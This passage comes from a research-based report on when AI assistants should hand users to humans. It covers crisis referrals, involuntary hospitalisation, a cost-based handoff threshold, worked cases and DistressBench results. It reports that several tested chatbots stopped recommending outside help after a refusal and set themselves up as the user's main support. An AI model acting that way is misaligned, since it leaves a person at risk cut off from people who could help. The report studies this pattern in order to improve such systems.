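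People at higher risk were less keen on resources and handoffs. On a scale where positive numbers favour these over continued conversation, the average was 1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year and 0.07 among those with at least two signs of risk. A score close to zero means the second group was evenly divided, not that it opposed handoffs.

The best reply to the complaint is that unwelcome advice can still be right. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 users and mental health professionals about chatbot refusals, many of which included a referral. Both groups rated the long-term effects as better than the short-term ones. One user said in an interview that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help, though he had been angry at the time. Therapists in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based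 Chatbots* had the opposite complaint, that the chatbots weren't directive enough in a crisis.

A referral is worth annoying the user only if it gets them to help. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended one. Only 8% had been actively suicidal, so a helpline may not have suited many of the others. After the conversation, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer.

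Varadarajan and colleagues also found that people whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support were no more likely to report contacting a professional. People whose chatbot had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. That link may not be causal, since people who already have good friends may get more of these suggestions. Still, an assistant that has mentioned a hotline twice without success has good reason to ask about a friend instead of mentioning the hotline a third time.

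### Is there a human to reach?

When Varadarajan and colleagues asked people why they turned to AI, 30.7% said that professional help was unaffordable and 29.2% said that it wasn't available soon enough. Language can also be a barrier. The 988 Lifeline uses interpreters for calls in many languages, but it offers text and chat only in English and Spanish.

A chatbot can also refer people to crisis lines in the wrong country. In *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, published in late 2025, Hart described telling several chatbots that he was in London, was thinking of hurting himself and needed a crisis line. ChatGPT and Gemini gave him British numbers. Claude, Character.AI and DeepSeek gave him American ones, though some added a few international numbers or asked where he was. Meta AI refused to answer. The company called this a technical glitch and fixed it.

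Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes a test of 29 chatbots in which wrong emergency numbers were the biggest problem. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 gave unsuitable numbers at first, according to Scienceline. Someone in acute distress may not have the energy to look for the right number. The assistant should still refer the user, but it should ask where they are or use a verified directory, as Claude's banner now does.

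Lack of access to therapy also explains less about why people turn to AI than it seems to. Of the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed, 71.3% were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. Only 18.8% gave a practical barrier such as cost as their main reason for using AI, while 49% gave a reason to do with other people, such as not wanting to be a burden, which cheaper therapy wouldn't solve.

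A handoff can fail even when a human is available, because the user may be unreachable. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) studied Sona, a mental health chatbot with clinicians on call. Staff of a digital therapeutics company co-wrote the paper. When a user reported suicidal thoughts in a questionnaire, a clinician tried to phone them, on average within about 11 minutes. In the first phase, clinicians reached only 25 of 81 people. In the second, which also covered disclosures in the chat and added text messages, they reached 73 of 172.

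So even a well-staffed service fails to reach most of the people its staff are worried about. Of the 56 people the clinicians never reached in the first phase, 48 later used the chatbot again. If Sona had locked them out until they spoke to a clinician, many would have had neither the chatbot nor a clinician.

### Does the human decide any better?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. Reviewers struggle to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and their presence makes a faulty system look safe. When something goes wrong, the reviewer is a convenient person to blame.

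Green had tested part of this with Yiling Chen in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). They gave people information about criminal defendants, along with a computer's risk score, and asked them to predict what the defendants would do if released before trial. The participants' predictions were less accurate than the score alone, and they couldn't judge how accurate their own predictions or the score had been. The participants were online workers rather than judges, so professionals might do better.

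But professionals also defer to AI. In a 2023 study led by Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group chose the right category about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

This is strong evidence against having an employee approve an assistant's loan refusals by the hundred. Green proposes that agencies show their form of human oversight works before relying on it, and open the evidence to public scrutiny. A lender could do something similar by planting known errors among the refusals and counting how many the reviewers catch.

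The objection is weaker when the human takes over the case. A 988 counsellor asks their own questions, and a paramedic can take a heart tracing. The counsellor may not be much better at forecasting suicide, since predictions from risk factors alone do only slightly better than chance, according to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* But even if their judgement is no better, the human can still act. A counsellor can bring the caller's sister into the conversation, and a refund clerk can pay the refund.

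In a warm transfer, the human taking over could still defer to the assistant's judgment. A counsellor who receives a note calling the user "low risk" may ask fewer questions. The assistant should pass on what the user said and did, without its own assessment.

### Can the human do harm?

The most troubling evidence concerns involuntary hospitalisation. In *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy studied emergency psychiatric evaluations in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Some physicians there hospitalise people more readily than others, and chance largely determines which physician a person sees, so the researchers could compare similar people who got different decisions.

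Among people whom some physicians would hospitalise and others wouldn't, hospitalisation nearly doubled the probability of a violent crime charge and of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months. The result comes from one county and covers only these borderline cases, so it doesn't show that hospital harms people whom every physician would admit. But borderline cases are the ones a more cautious alert system would add.

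Police visits carry their own risk. The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings recorded signs of mental illness in about one in five of the people killed. Most of those encounters didn't begin with a crisis line or a chatbot, so the figure doesn't measure the risk of a welfare check, but it explains why some people fear one.

In the Sona study, an alert rarely meant immediate danger. In its second phase, the clinicians completed 71 suicide assessments and classed only one as acute. That user described a concrete plan by text message and declined to make a safety plan, and the clinician couldn't reach their emergency contact. The clinician called the county crisis service, which worked with the police to visit the user. The user denied any suicidal intent and stayed at home. Glasner and colleagues don't report any harm from the visit, and nobody can know what would have happened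 without it. If Sona had sent the police after every alert, nearly all the visits to people it had assessed would have been unnecessary by its own criteria.

Defenders of handoffs can answer that crisis lines rarely send emergency services and treat doing so as a last resort. This is a good argument for telling someone to call 988, and for calling an ambulance when a suicide attempt is under way, but it doesn't justify a company sending police to a user whom nobody has spoken to.

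### Do people stop talking?

Therapists have long faced this problem. Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. About 70% feared practical consequences, above all being sent to hospital against their will, and many believed that disclosing even mild suicidal thoughts could lead to this. The study included only clients who had hidden such thoughts, so it can't show how common concealment is. Some of the fear was mistaken, which suggests that therapists could reduce it by explaining when they would act.

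A past escalation can make the fear worse. Nev Jones and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 people aged 16 to 27 who had been hospitalised involuntarily. Most described losing trust, and some kept seeing a clinician but stopped mentioning suicidal feelings. A psychologist told Tang and colleagues that after an escalation, her clients sometimes say they won't tell her anything again. She can try to repair the relationship in later sessions, but she doubts a chatbot could.

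Reporting threats against others may do similar harm. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) found that homicides rose by about 5% in US states that required therapists to warn potential victims. He suggested that patients might say less, or that therapists might avoid dangerous patients. One study of state laws isn't conclusive, but it is a reason to be cautious about loosening the criteria for reporting chatbot users to the police.

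Evidence from chatbot users is thinner. One man told Siddals and colleagues that he began to avoid certain subjects after a chatbot flagged one of his messages. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21.3% said they used AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody to watch him if a hospital admitted her. A referral that doesn't address his care gives her no new reason to call.

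The Sona study offers some evidence on the other side. Before the questionnaire, the app told users that a member of the clinical team would contact them if their answers raised safety concerns. Even so, 13% reported suicidal thoughts in the first phase and 20.5% in the second, which recruited people with more symptoms. But interviews with seven users whom the clinicians had contacted suggest that users hadn't fully taken in the warning. Several were surprised that a person got in touch, including some who remembered reading that one might. Users who believe the warning might disclose less. The interviewees mostly appreciated the contact, though one was uneasy about giving an emergency contact's number to a stranger on the phone.

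Hiding the possibility of an alert would avoid that only until people learned of the first alert, and it would deceive them about something that matters to them. It is better for the assistant to tell users who might read the chat and what would lead to a call, because they then have less reason to imagine the worst.

### May a competent adult refuse?

Adults can generally refuse medical treatment even when refusing endangers them. In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 adds that an unwise decision doesn't by itself show that someone lacks the capacity to decide. Neither does mental illness. A 2007 review led by David Okai found that, in the typical study, about 29% of psychiatric inpatients lacked the capacity to make treatment decisions. If the same principle applies to handoffs, an assistant should clearly offer to hand the user to a human and accept the answer without pressing.

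Clinicians reply that a suicidal crisis can temporarily take away the ability to weigh a decision, especially when alcohol, panic or lack of sleep is involved. A clinician told Ajmani and colleagues that people considering suicide are often also considering getting help. The wish to die often passes. David Owens and colleagues (2002) reviewed studies of people who had harmed themselves and found that about 7% had died by suicide after nine or more years. That is far above the rate in the general population, but the great majority had not died by suicide.

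A chatbot is poorly equipped to judge someone's capacity to make decisions from a few messages. It can repeat an offer of human help without judging this, because asking again doesn't override the person's decision. Autonomy is a much stronger objection to telling a third party than to asking again. Imminent danger can justify telling someone, since the person may die before they can change their mind, but low mood or an old diagnosis can't.

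The man with the tight chest has the same right to stay at home. The assistant should still ask why he doesn't want the ambulance. If he is worried about the bill or about who will collect his children, he is refusing because of a practical problem that the assistant may be able to help him solve, not because he has decided that the risk is acceptable.

### Referring is not withdrawing

Much of the case against insisting runs together several things an assistant might do.

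| What happens | Main harm | Can the user avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives a referral and keeps talking | The number is wrong, or the wording sounds like a brush-off | Yes, by ignoring it |
| The assistant repeats the same referral | Frustration, and no progress towards help | Partly, by changing the subject |
| The assistant ends or pauses the chat | The user loses the support they were using | No |
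| The operator alerts someone without consent | Forced intervention, and less disclosure later | No |

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) calls the damage from abruptly ending a conversation "abrupt refusal secondary harm". The paper argues that a scripted disclaimer can leave a distressed user alone just after they have opened up. It relies mainly on users' accounts and doesn't measure how often this happens. The mandatory pause in California's failed AB 1988 would have exposed everyone who repeated a crisis statement to this risk.

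Staying in the chat isn't enough if the assistant only repeats itself. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when an assistant repeats a refusal word for word, the user either escalates or gives up. One of the professionals Tang and colleagues interviewed suggested asking the user which of two crisis services they would be more likely to try. This is still a referral, but it gives the user a choice and keeps the conversation going.

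The best argument for stopping a conversation is that some conversations do harm. ChatGPT would not have helped Allan Brooks out of his delusion by continuing to support it. An assistant in that position should stop supporting the delusion, but it can still talk to the user about sleep or about who he could show his work to.

### Does staying in the conversation solve the problem?

An assistant that keeps the conversation open while offering to connect the user with a human avoids most of the harm of dismissing them, and the user still has some support when no human is available. This approach also avoids forced intervention, as long as nobody sends an alert. But an assistant that stays may stop trying to bring in anyone else.

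*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down every referral, up to ten times. All the chatbots made a referral at the start, but eight dropped it after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. When the user said they would rather keep talking, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It asked whether the user was safe but didn't mention outside help in that reply.

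The chatbots that stopped recommending help soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. At the other extreme, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through nearly all ten refusals but rarely asked about safety once the user changed the subject. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, only 2% included a question about what was stopping the user. The simulated user gave the same scripted refusals whatever the chatbot wrote, so the study can't show which approach would have changed a real person's mind.

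Sophie Rottenberg's death shows the danger of a chatbot becoming someone's main support, because the people around her didn't learn how ill she was. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that many people feel they can't turn to each other because they think they are a burden. A chatbot is always available and can't be worn out, so they can go on believing this. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 16.3% said AI was their only support, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. People with no other support would lose the most if the chat ended, and have the most to gain from one other person knowing.

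If a user refuses to contact a human, the assistant would do better to accept that for the moment, keep talking and ask what makes contact difficult. If the user fears the police, the assistant can explain when a crisis line sends them. If the user doesn't want to worry a friend, it can help write a short message asking only whether the friend is free to talk tomorrow. If the danger grows, it should suggest the crisis line again, even if the user refused earlier. Each of these steps has some support from users or clinicians, but Nepal and colleagues note that nobody has tested which kind of persistence leads people to seek help.

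## Which situations should trigger a handoff?

A handoff can do harm, and so can keeping a case that needed a human. Four quantities are enough to weigh one against the other:

- p is the probability that the case needs a human
- B is the benefit if it does and the handoff reaches one
- q is the chance that the handoff reaches one
- C is the cost of a needless handoff.

If the case needs a human, handing over brings an expected benefit of qB. If it doesn't, handing over costs C. The assistant should therefore hand over when pqB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

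p > C / (C + qB)

The right-hand side is the handoff threshold. Only the ratio of B to C matters, so the units can be anything. The invented values below show how much the threshold changes.

| Case | B | C | q | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A possibly suicidal user, and the referral always reaches a counsellor | 100 | 1 | 1 | About 1% |
| The same user, but only one referral in five reaches a counsellor | 100 | 1 | 0.2 | About 5% |
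| A customer with a small billing problem | 3 | 1 | 1 | 25% |

In the first row, the assistant should give the referral even if about 98 of every 100 people who get it don't need it. In the third row, it should try to solve the problem itself unless there is at least a one-in-four chance that it can't.

In the second row, a worse route to help leads to fewer referrals because a referral that rarely works is worth less. The arithmetic is right, even though the result looks perverse. But an operator can usually do more good by raising q than by adjusting the threshold. If a direct connection raised q from 0.2 to 1, every needed handoff would be worth five times as much.

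### Where the rule comes from

The rule comes from C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 work on pattern recognition, which set out when a machine should decline to classify something. If the penalty is c for declining and 1 for a mistake, the machine should answer only when its confidence is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the machine answers only if its confidence is above 80%.

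Doctors have had a version of this rule since 1975, when Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease. Replacing H with C gives the rule above when q = 1. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors will treat malaria when it is fairly unlikely, because it kills quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy. The same reasoning covers sending a patient to a higher level of care, as *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* points out.

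Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to declining to answer, no matter who takes the case next. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) argues that this is a mistake. It gives the example of a model that is bad at detecting a type of melanoma without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. The model should also pass on fewer cases from a group of people the doctor is biased against. The paper calls this approach "learning to defer". In its simplest form, set out in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), the model defers whenever the human is at least as likely to be right.

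*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) adds penalties for mistakes and for asking to this comparison, using a junior AI agent that can pass its work to a senior one. Suppose the senior is right 95% of the time, the penalty for a mistake is 100 and the penalty for asking is 1. If the junior has no work left to do on the task, it should ask when its chance of being wrong is above 6%. The formula at the start of this section, with q = 0.95, gives a threshold of only about 1%.

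The thresholds differ because the senior agent's answer replaces the junior's, so it can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The 6% threshold suits a handoff to a refund clerk who takes over the decision. The 1% threshold suits a handoff to a crisis counsellor, provided the assistant keeps talking to the user, because the counsellor adds to the user's existing help instead of replacing it.

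C also changes when the humans are busy. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) modelled an AI system that sends doubtful cases to a queue of experts, where each handoff makes later cases wait. In a simple version of their model, in which no further cases arrive, adding a case to a queue of nine creates ten times as much waiting as adding it to an empty one. The best threshold therefore changes with the length of the queue.

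That is sensible for billing questions, where a company could let its bot try a little longer before handing off on a busy Monday morning, but it would be a terrible way to treat suicidal users. Saketos and colleagues assume that the system can't choose whom the experts see first. An operator can make that choice, so it should move urgent cases to the front of the queue and keep their handoff threshold unchanged.

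### What the formula leaves out

B and C have to include what happens to the user, because an operator can misuse the formula by counting only its own gains and losses. A company that sets C to an employee's wages and B to the value of keeping the customer will get a high threshold and conclude that it should hide the button for reaching a person.

A legal right to a human doesn't depend on the formula. If Article 22 entitles a loan applicant to human intervention, the bank must provide it even when the refusal is almost certainly correct, and the applicant doesn't have to show that a human would help.

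The formula handles consent badly too. If an operator treats an alert to someone's mother as a handoff with a large C, a large enough B will always justify it. Most people think a competent adult's refusal should count for more than that, at least until the danger is imminent. The formula also leaves out how much a harm matters to a particular person. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for this to the medical version, so that a patient who minds a drug's side effects twice as much needs twice the probability of disease before taking it.

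The hardest problem is that the assistant may not know p. Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* partly addresses this by requiring the system to know only whether p is above or below the threshold. An 88% chance and a 96% chance lead to the same decision when the threshold is 80%. An assistant can similarly tell that crushing chest pain has more than a 1% chance of being serious, without knowing whether the figure is 10% or 40%.

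This doesn't help when the estimate itself is poor, as it is for suicide. According to *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*, clinicians had given a low-risk rating to nearly half of the patients who later died by suicide. As Qian (2026) argues in *Removable Defects*, history is also a poor guide to rare disasters, and a system that hands over well will stop producing examples to learn from. Saketos and colleagues face a similar difficulty because their system gets no feedback on whether the answers it kept were right. They assume the worst about each kind of case until experts have reviewed enough examples of it.

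An assistant can do the same by following fixed rules for the dangerous cases. It can treat every red flag as an emergency and ask every user who sounds hopeless whether they are thinking about suicide, without first guessing who is likely to say yes.

Operators also need to choose the threshold deliberately, because models have their own. In *Act or Escalate?*, researchers told models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked whether to act on it or pass it to a human. GPT-5-mini acted more often than not once accuracy was above about 53%, whereas GPT-5-nano did so only above 91%. Newer models will have different thresholds, but these won't necessarily reflect how serious a given operator's mistakes would be.

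### Six reasons a human is needed

The reason a human is needed is a better guide to handoffs than a list of topics, such as suicide or fraud, because it shows what the human has to be able to do. With only a list, the assistant would know when to hand over the user but not how.

| Reason | Form of handoff | If the user refuses | What the assistant does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to life | Referral to an emergency or crisis service, or a direct connection if there is one | Insist, but vary the approach | Keeps talking and asks about safety |
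| The law reserves the decision for a person | Warm transfer to someone with the power to decide | Don't decide in their place | Gathers documents and explains the process |
| The assistant lacks authority | Warm transfer | Accept it, and say what will stay undone | Does everything within its limits |
| The assistant can't observe a crucial fact | Referral with a deadline, such as "today" | Insist if the unseen fact could be dangerous | Asks questions and says what would make it urgent |
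| Repeated failure | Offer of a warm transfer | Accept it, and offer again after the next failure | Tries a different approach |
| The user asks for a person | Warm transfer, or a referral if the assistant can't make one | Doesn't arise | Helps while the user waits, if they want it to |

When there are several reasons for a handoff, danger to life comes first. Suppose a customer disputing a late fee writes that she can't see a way out of her debts and has thought about ending her life. The bank's assistant should ask whether she is safe and put her in touch with a crisis line. It should still have a person review the fee, since the debt is part of what is frightening her.

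The assistant can decline to help the man with a tight chest choose an antacid as part of insisting that he talk to a human. It has no similar reason to stop talking to a suicidal user about their job or their sister.

Some laws require a human to make a decision, while others only give people the right to ask for human review. A patient can't waive California's ban on AI refusals of care by telling the insurer's chatbot to decide, so the chatbot should hand the decision to a human even if the patient objects. When a person only has a right to ask for review, as with many automated loan refusals, the assistant should tell them about the right, explain how to use it and leave the choice to them.

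An agent can apply a limit on its authority without estimating p. It may be 99.9% sure that a customer deserves a $200 refund, but if its limit is $100, a human has to approve the refund. Logs should separate these handoffs from those caused by low confidence, as Shahid and colleagues propose. Otherwise, an engineer might see a long list of handoffs, assume that the model has low confidence, and try to fix this by making it more willing to act alone.

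Some facts can't be learned from a chat. Qian proves that if a safe situation and a fatal one look identical to a detector, it lets both through at the same rate. Suppose that indigestion and a heart attack have produced exactly the same message. A detector that reads only messages can't tell which user needs a hospital. A better model wouldn't help, but a question or an examination would, because each brings in new information. For a mole that has changed shape, the assistant should tell the user to have a doctor look at it, say how soon, and explain what would make it more urgent.

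Each failed answer raises p. Suppose 5% of customers have a problem that only a human can solve, and the bot's answers to the other customers fail 10% of the time. After one failure, the probability that this customer needs a human is about 34%, and after two it is about 84%. With the 25% threshold for small billing problems, the bot should offer a person after the first failure. Xu's limit of three identical tool calls suits an agent stuck in a loop, but it would be too slow here. In practice, the 84% is somewhat too high, because a bot that has misunderstood a question once is likely to misunderstand it again, so the second failure adds less evidence than the first.

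When a customer asks for a person, the bot should transfer them without weighing whether the handoff is worthwhile. It can say in one sentence that it could fix the problem now, but it shouldn't make the customer argue. A general assistant that has no staff to transfer the user to has to say so plainly. Allan Brooks would have been better off if ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't alert anyone at OpenAI and that he should write to the company himself.

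### Why strong measures need stronger evidence

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and 0.15% of them are at risk of suicide, the estimate for ChatGPT in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). A detector that catches 95% of those at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 1,425 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly.

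| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,425 | 75 | 1,500 |
| Not at risk | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,410 | 988,590 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,425 of the 11,410 flags, or about one in eight, are correct, because 1% of the users who aren't at risk far outnumber all the users who are. For half the flags to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about 0.14% of the users who aren't at risk.

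Real tools for predicting suicide do much worse. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies of algorithms that mostly used health records. The algorithms caught between 45% and 82% of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide, and wrongly flagged 5% to 9% of the rest. If an algorithm of roughly this quality screened the general population, one in a thousand of the people it flagged as likely to die by suicide within a year would do so. A chatbot has an easier task, because it has to recognize what someone is saying now rather than predict what they will do next year. But the comparison suggests that one in eight isn't too pessimistic.

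Whether one in eight is good enough depends on what happens next. A gentle question takes only a few seconds of a user's time, so it is well worth asking eight people to find one who is at risk. For a call to the police, a 12.5% chance is too low if a needless visit does more than one-seventh as much harm as a needed visit is expected to do good. It probably is too low, because a needless visit can frighten the user, end in a forced hospital stay, and stop them from confiding in anyone again.

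The benefit of a strong measure is also only what it adds beyond the next gentlest step. If asking the user a question and calling their sister would have kept them safe, sending the police only adds harm. This is why the 988 Lifeline requires counsellors to use the least invasive step that could work.

Research in health care supports acting on weak evidence when the response is mild. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) describes an economic study of American primary care. In that study, a prediction tool could be worth its cost if as few as 0.8% of the patients it flagged went on to attempt suicide, when the response was a safety plan and some phone calls. The figure was 1.7% for a course of therapy, which costs more.

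Spittal and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion, that such algorithms are too inaccurate to screen people or decide who gets treatment first. The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Much of the danger in a risk score is that people will treat a low one as a reason to withhold help, and Spittal and colleagues want everyone treated in hospital for self-harm to have their needs assessed, whatever their score. A chatbot can follow both papers if it responds to a flag by asking a question and takes what the user has just said seriously even without one.

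The question also produces better evidence. Suppose, using invented rates, that 80% of the flagged users who are at risk say yes when the assistant asks whether they are thinking about suicide, and 2% of the other flagged users do. Then 1,140 users who are at risk and about 200 who are not would say yes. About 85% of the users who say yes would be at risk, compared with one in eight of all flagged users. The assistant should therefore ask before a human reviewer, such as those behind OpenAI's Trusted Contact, considers an alert. It should also stay alert after a denial, because 285 users who are at risk would say no.

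A flag and a review are not enough to justify calling the police without the user's consent. It would be reasonable to require, at a minimum, that an attempt appears to be under way or imminent and that no gentler step could work in time. If there is time, someone should also try to speak to the user first.

### A novelist researching suicide

A novelist asks what a family goes through in the week after a suicide, and how a police officer would break the news. Writers often ask such questions, and nothing in the request suggests that she is in danger. If the chance that she is in danger is well below 5%, the threshold for a referral that works one time in five, the assistant should answer her properly and leave out the hotline.

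Saying she is a novelist doesn't settle whether she is at risk, because the claim may be false and novelists can be suicidal too. The assistant should notice if she starts writing "I" instead of "she", if her questions turn from how the characters feel to practical details the scene doesn't need, or if she seems to need answers by tonight rather than by the end of the chapter. Any of these would justify asking whether some of this is about her.

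If she says no and nothing else is worrying, the assistant should believe her and return to the chapter. If she says yes, it should respond as it would to any suicidal user. It doesn't have to abandon the novel, which may be her way of talking about her own suicidal thoughts. In either case, it should leave out details that would help someone harm themselves, but doing so doesn't require a handoff.

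The novelist's case also shows that a detector's mistakes aren't spread evenly across users. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of users overall may almost never flag someone who uses the chatbot for recipes, but flag a crime writer, a suicide researcher or a grieving father nearly every time. Once one of them has answered the question, the assistant shouldn't ask it again in that conversation without a new reason.

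### A patient who can't afford a doctor

For two days, a woman without health insurance has had a burning pain when she urinates. She tells the assistant that she can't afford a doctor. If it replies that she should see one, q is close to zero, and she learns nothing new.

When q is low, the assistant should look for a handoff with a higher q, such as a community health centre that charges according to income or a cheap online consultation. It can help her find one nearby and write down what to say. Applying the formula mechanically would instead mean referring her less, and poor people would then get fewer referrals for the same illness.

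Madras and colleagues compare the model with the doctor who would take the case, but here there is probably no such doctor, so the assistant should also do more itself. It should ask about fever, back pain, vomiting and pregnancy, any of which would make a likely bladder infection more urgent. It should say that she will probably need antibiotics, which it can't prescribe, and tell her which changes mean she should go to hospital that day. A vague answer meant to push her towards a doctor would leave her worse off.

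The cost of care still matters when the danger is greater. Suppose the man with the tight chest is uninsured, and a large bill would make a needless trip to hospital ten times as bad for him. With B = 100, C = 10 and q = 1, his threshold rises from about 1% to about 9%. If there is a 10% chance that the tightness isn't indigestion, he should still go, but the decision is much closer and his reluctance is easier to understand.

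He should decide how much the bill matters, so the assistant shouldn't understate the urgency because he sounds poor. It should tell him to call an ambulance, and add that American emergency departments generally have to examine him and stabilise an emergency whether or not he can pay. They can bill him later, but hospitals often offer financial assistance that he can apply for once he is safe.

### A user who says "no hotlines"

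A man writes that he has been thinking about suicide for weeks and adds, "no hotlines, I've tried them." He has refused one kind of handoff, but not all human help.

His refusal lowers q for that referral. Suppose his chance of contacting a crisis line falls from 20% to 2%. With B = 100 and C = 1, the threshold for mentioning it again rises from about 5% to about 33%. If he has a 30% chance of texting a friend, the threshold for suggesting that is only about 3%. The assistant should therefore stop suggesting the crisis line for now and ask who else knows how he has been feeling.

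The assistant also needs to find out how much danger the user is in, using the questions a 988 counsellor would ask. It can ask what went wrong when he called the hotline, since a long wait and a visit from the police are different problems. If a counsellor hung up on him, he may be willing to try a text service.

In one of OpenAI's published sample replies, the assistant uses some of this approach with a frightened user who believes aircraft are putting thoughts in their head. It asks whether they would feel okay talking to a mental health professional, a trusted friend or relative, or a doctor. It then mentions 988, which this man has ruled out, but goes on to offer to keep talking and asks what feels most frightening.

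The assistant should set aside the man's request if the danger becomes immediate. If he writes that he has already hurt himself or is about to, p is far above any of these thresholds. The assistant should tell him to call emergency services now, or to have whoever is nearest call. It should say that it remembers what he asked and is raising this anyway because he could die tonight. Then it should stay in the conversation and ask whether anyone is in the house with him.

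## How can the behaviour be audited, and what have tests found?

A fair test has to grade each reply against what a good reply to that particular user would contain. A test that only checked for a hotline number would fail an assistant that respected a user's request for no hotlines, and pass one that pasted the number under every message. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) does this with a separate marking scheme for each conversation, written by clinicians. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, published the results in October 2026.

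### How DistressBench works

Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 English conversations. The fictional users include people planning a suicide, recovering from an attempt, grieving, or living with psychosis or an eating disorder. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in almost all the others.

Each marking scheme lists about ten things the reply should do or avoid, such as giving the 988 crisis line number, and gives each a weight from 1 to 20. If a scheme had three criteria with weights of 18, 12 and 10, a reply that met the first two would score 30 out of 40, or 75%. A language model drafted most of the schemes from the clinicians' notes, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the draft criteria and added 1,731 of their own.

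Three AI judges decide by majority whether a reply meets each criterion. To check the judges, three clinicians graded replies to 75 of the conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judges' agreement with the clinicians averaged 0.73, while the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.64. A second panel of entirely different judges was stricter but ranked the same five models at the top, in the same order.

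Rein and colleagues ran 25 models through every conversation three times. The best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. The clinicians' own sample replies scored 98.7%, so the criteria are achievable, although the clinicians, unlike the models, could see the marking scheme. Muse Spark 1.2 met every criterion in 40.4% of conversations, and the median model did so in 2.3%.

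| Dimension | What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Recognise the distress and its type | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Compassion | Show empathy without flattery | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| De-escalation | Give practical steps that reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Resources | Give the right crisis service or other help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Disclaimers | Explain that it isn't a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |
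| No moralising | Avoid shaming or talking down | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| No harm | Avoid dangerous suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |

The models are very good at avoiding harmful or judgemental remarks, and much worse at giving practical help. The low score for disclaimers matters less than it seems, because the drafting model put a disclaimer criterion in every scheme by default, and the clinicians left these criteria with only about 5% of the total weight.

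The ranking also favours long replies, because they have more chances to meet a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and it falls to seventh place after an adjustment for length. That adjustment is probably too harsh, since a safety plan takes up space. But someone in acute distress may not read 747 words, and the score has no penalty for this.

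It is also unclear whether a higher score means a better reply overall. The replies the clinicians said they would be willing to send met 66.5% of the criteria on average, compared with 58.2% for the rest. But the clinicians barely agreed about which replies to send, so this is weak support for the score.

### The recognition-action gap

The recognition-action gap is how often a model that recognises a crisis omits a step to connect the user with help. In DistressBench, a conversation counts as recognised if the reply meets every identification criterion, and as part of the gap if that reply also misses at least one resources criterion. Across all 25 models, the gap was 35.3% (12,824 of 36,337 recognised conversations). It was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

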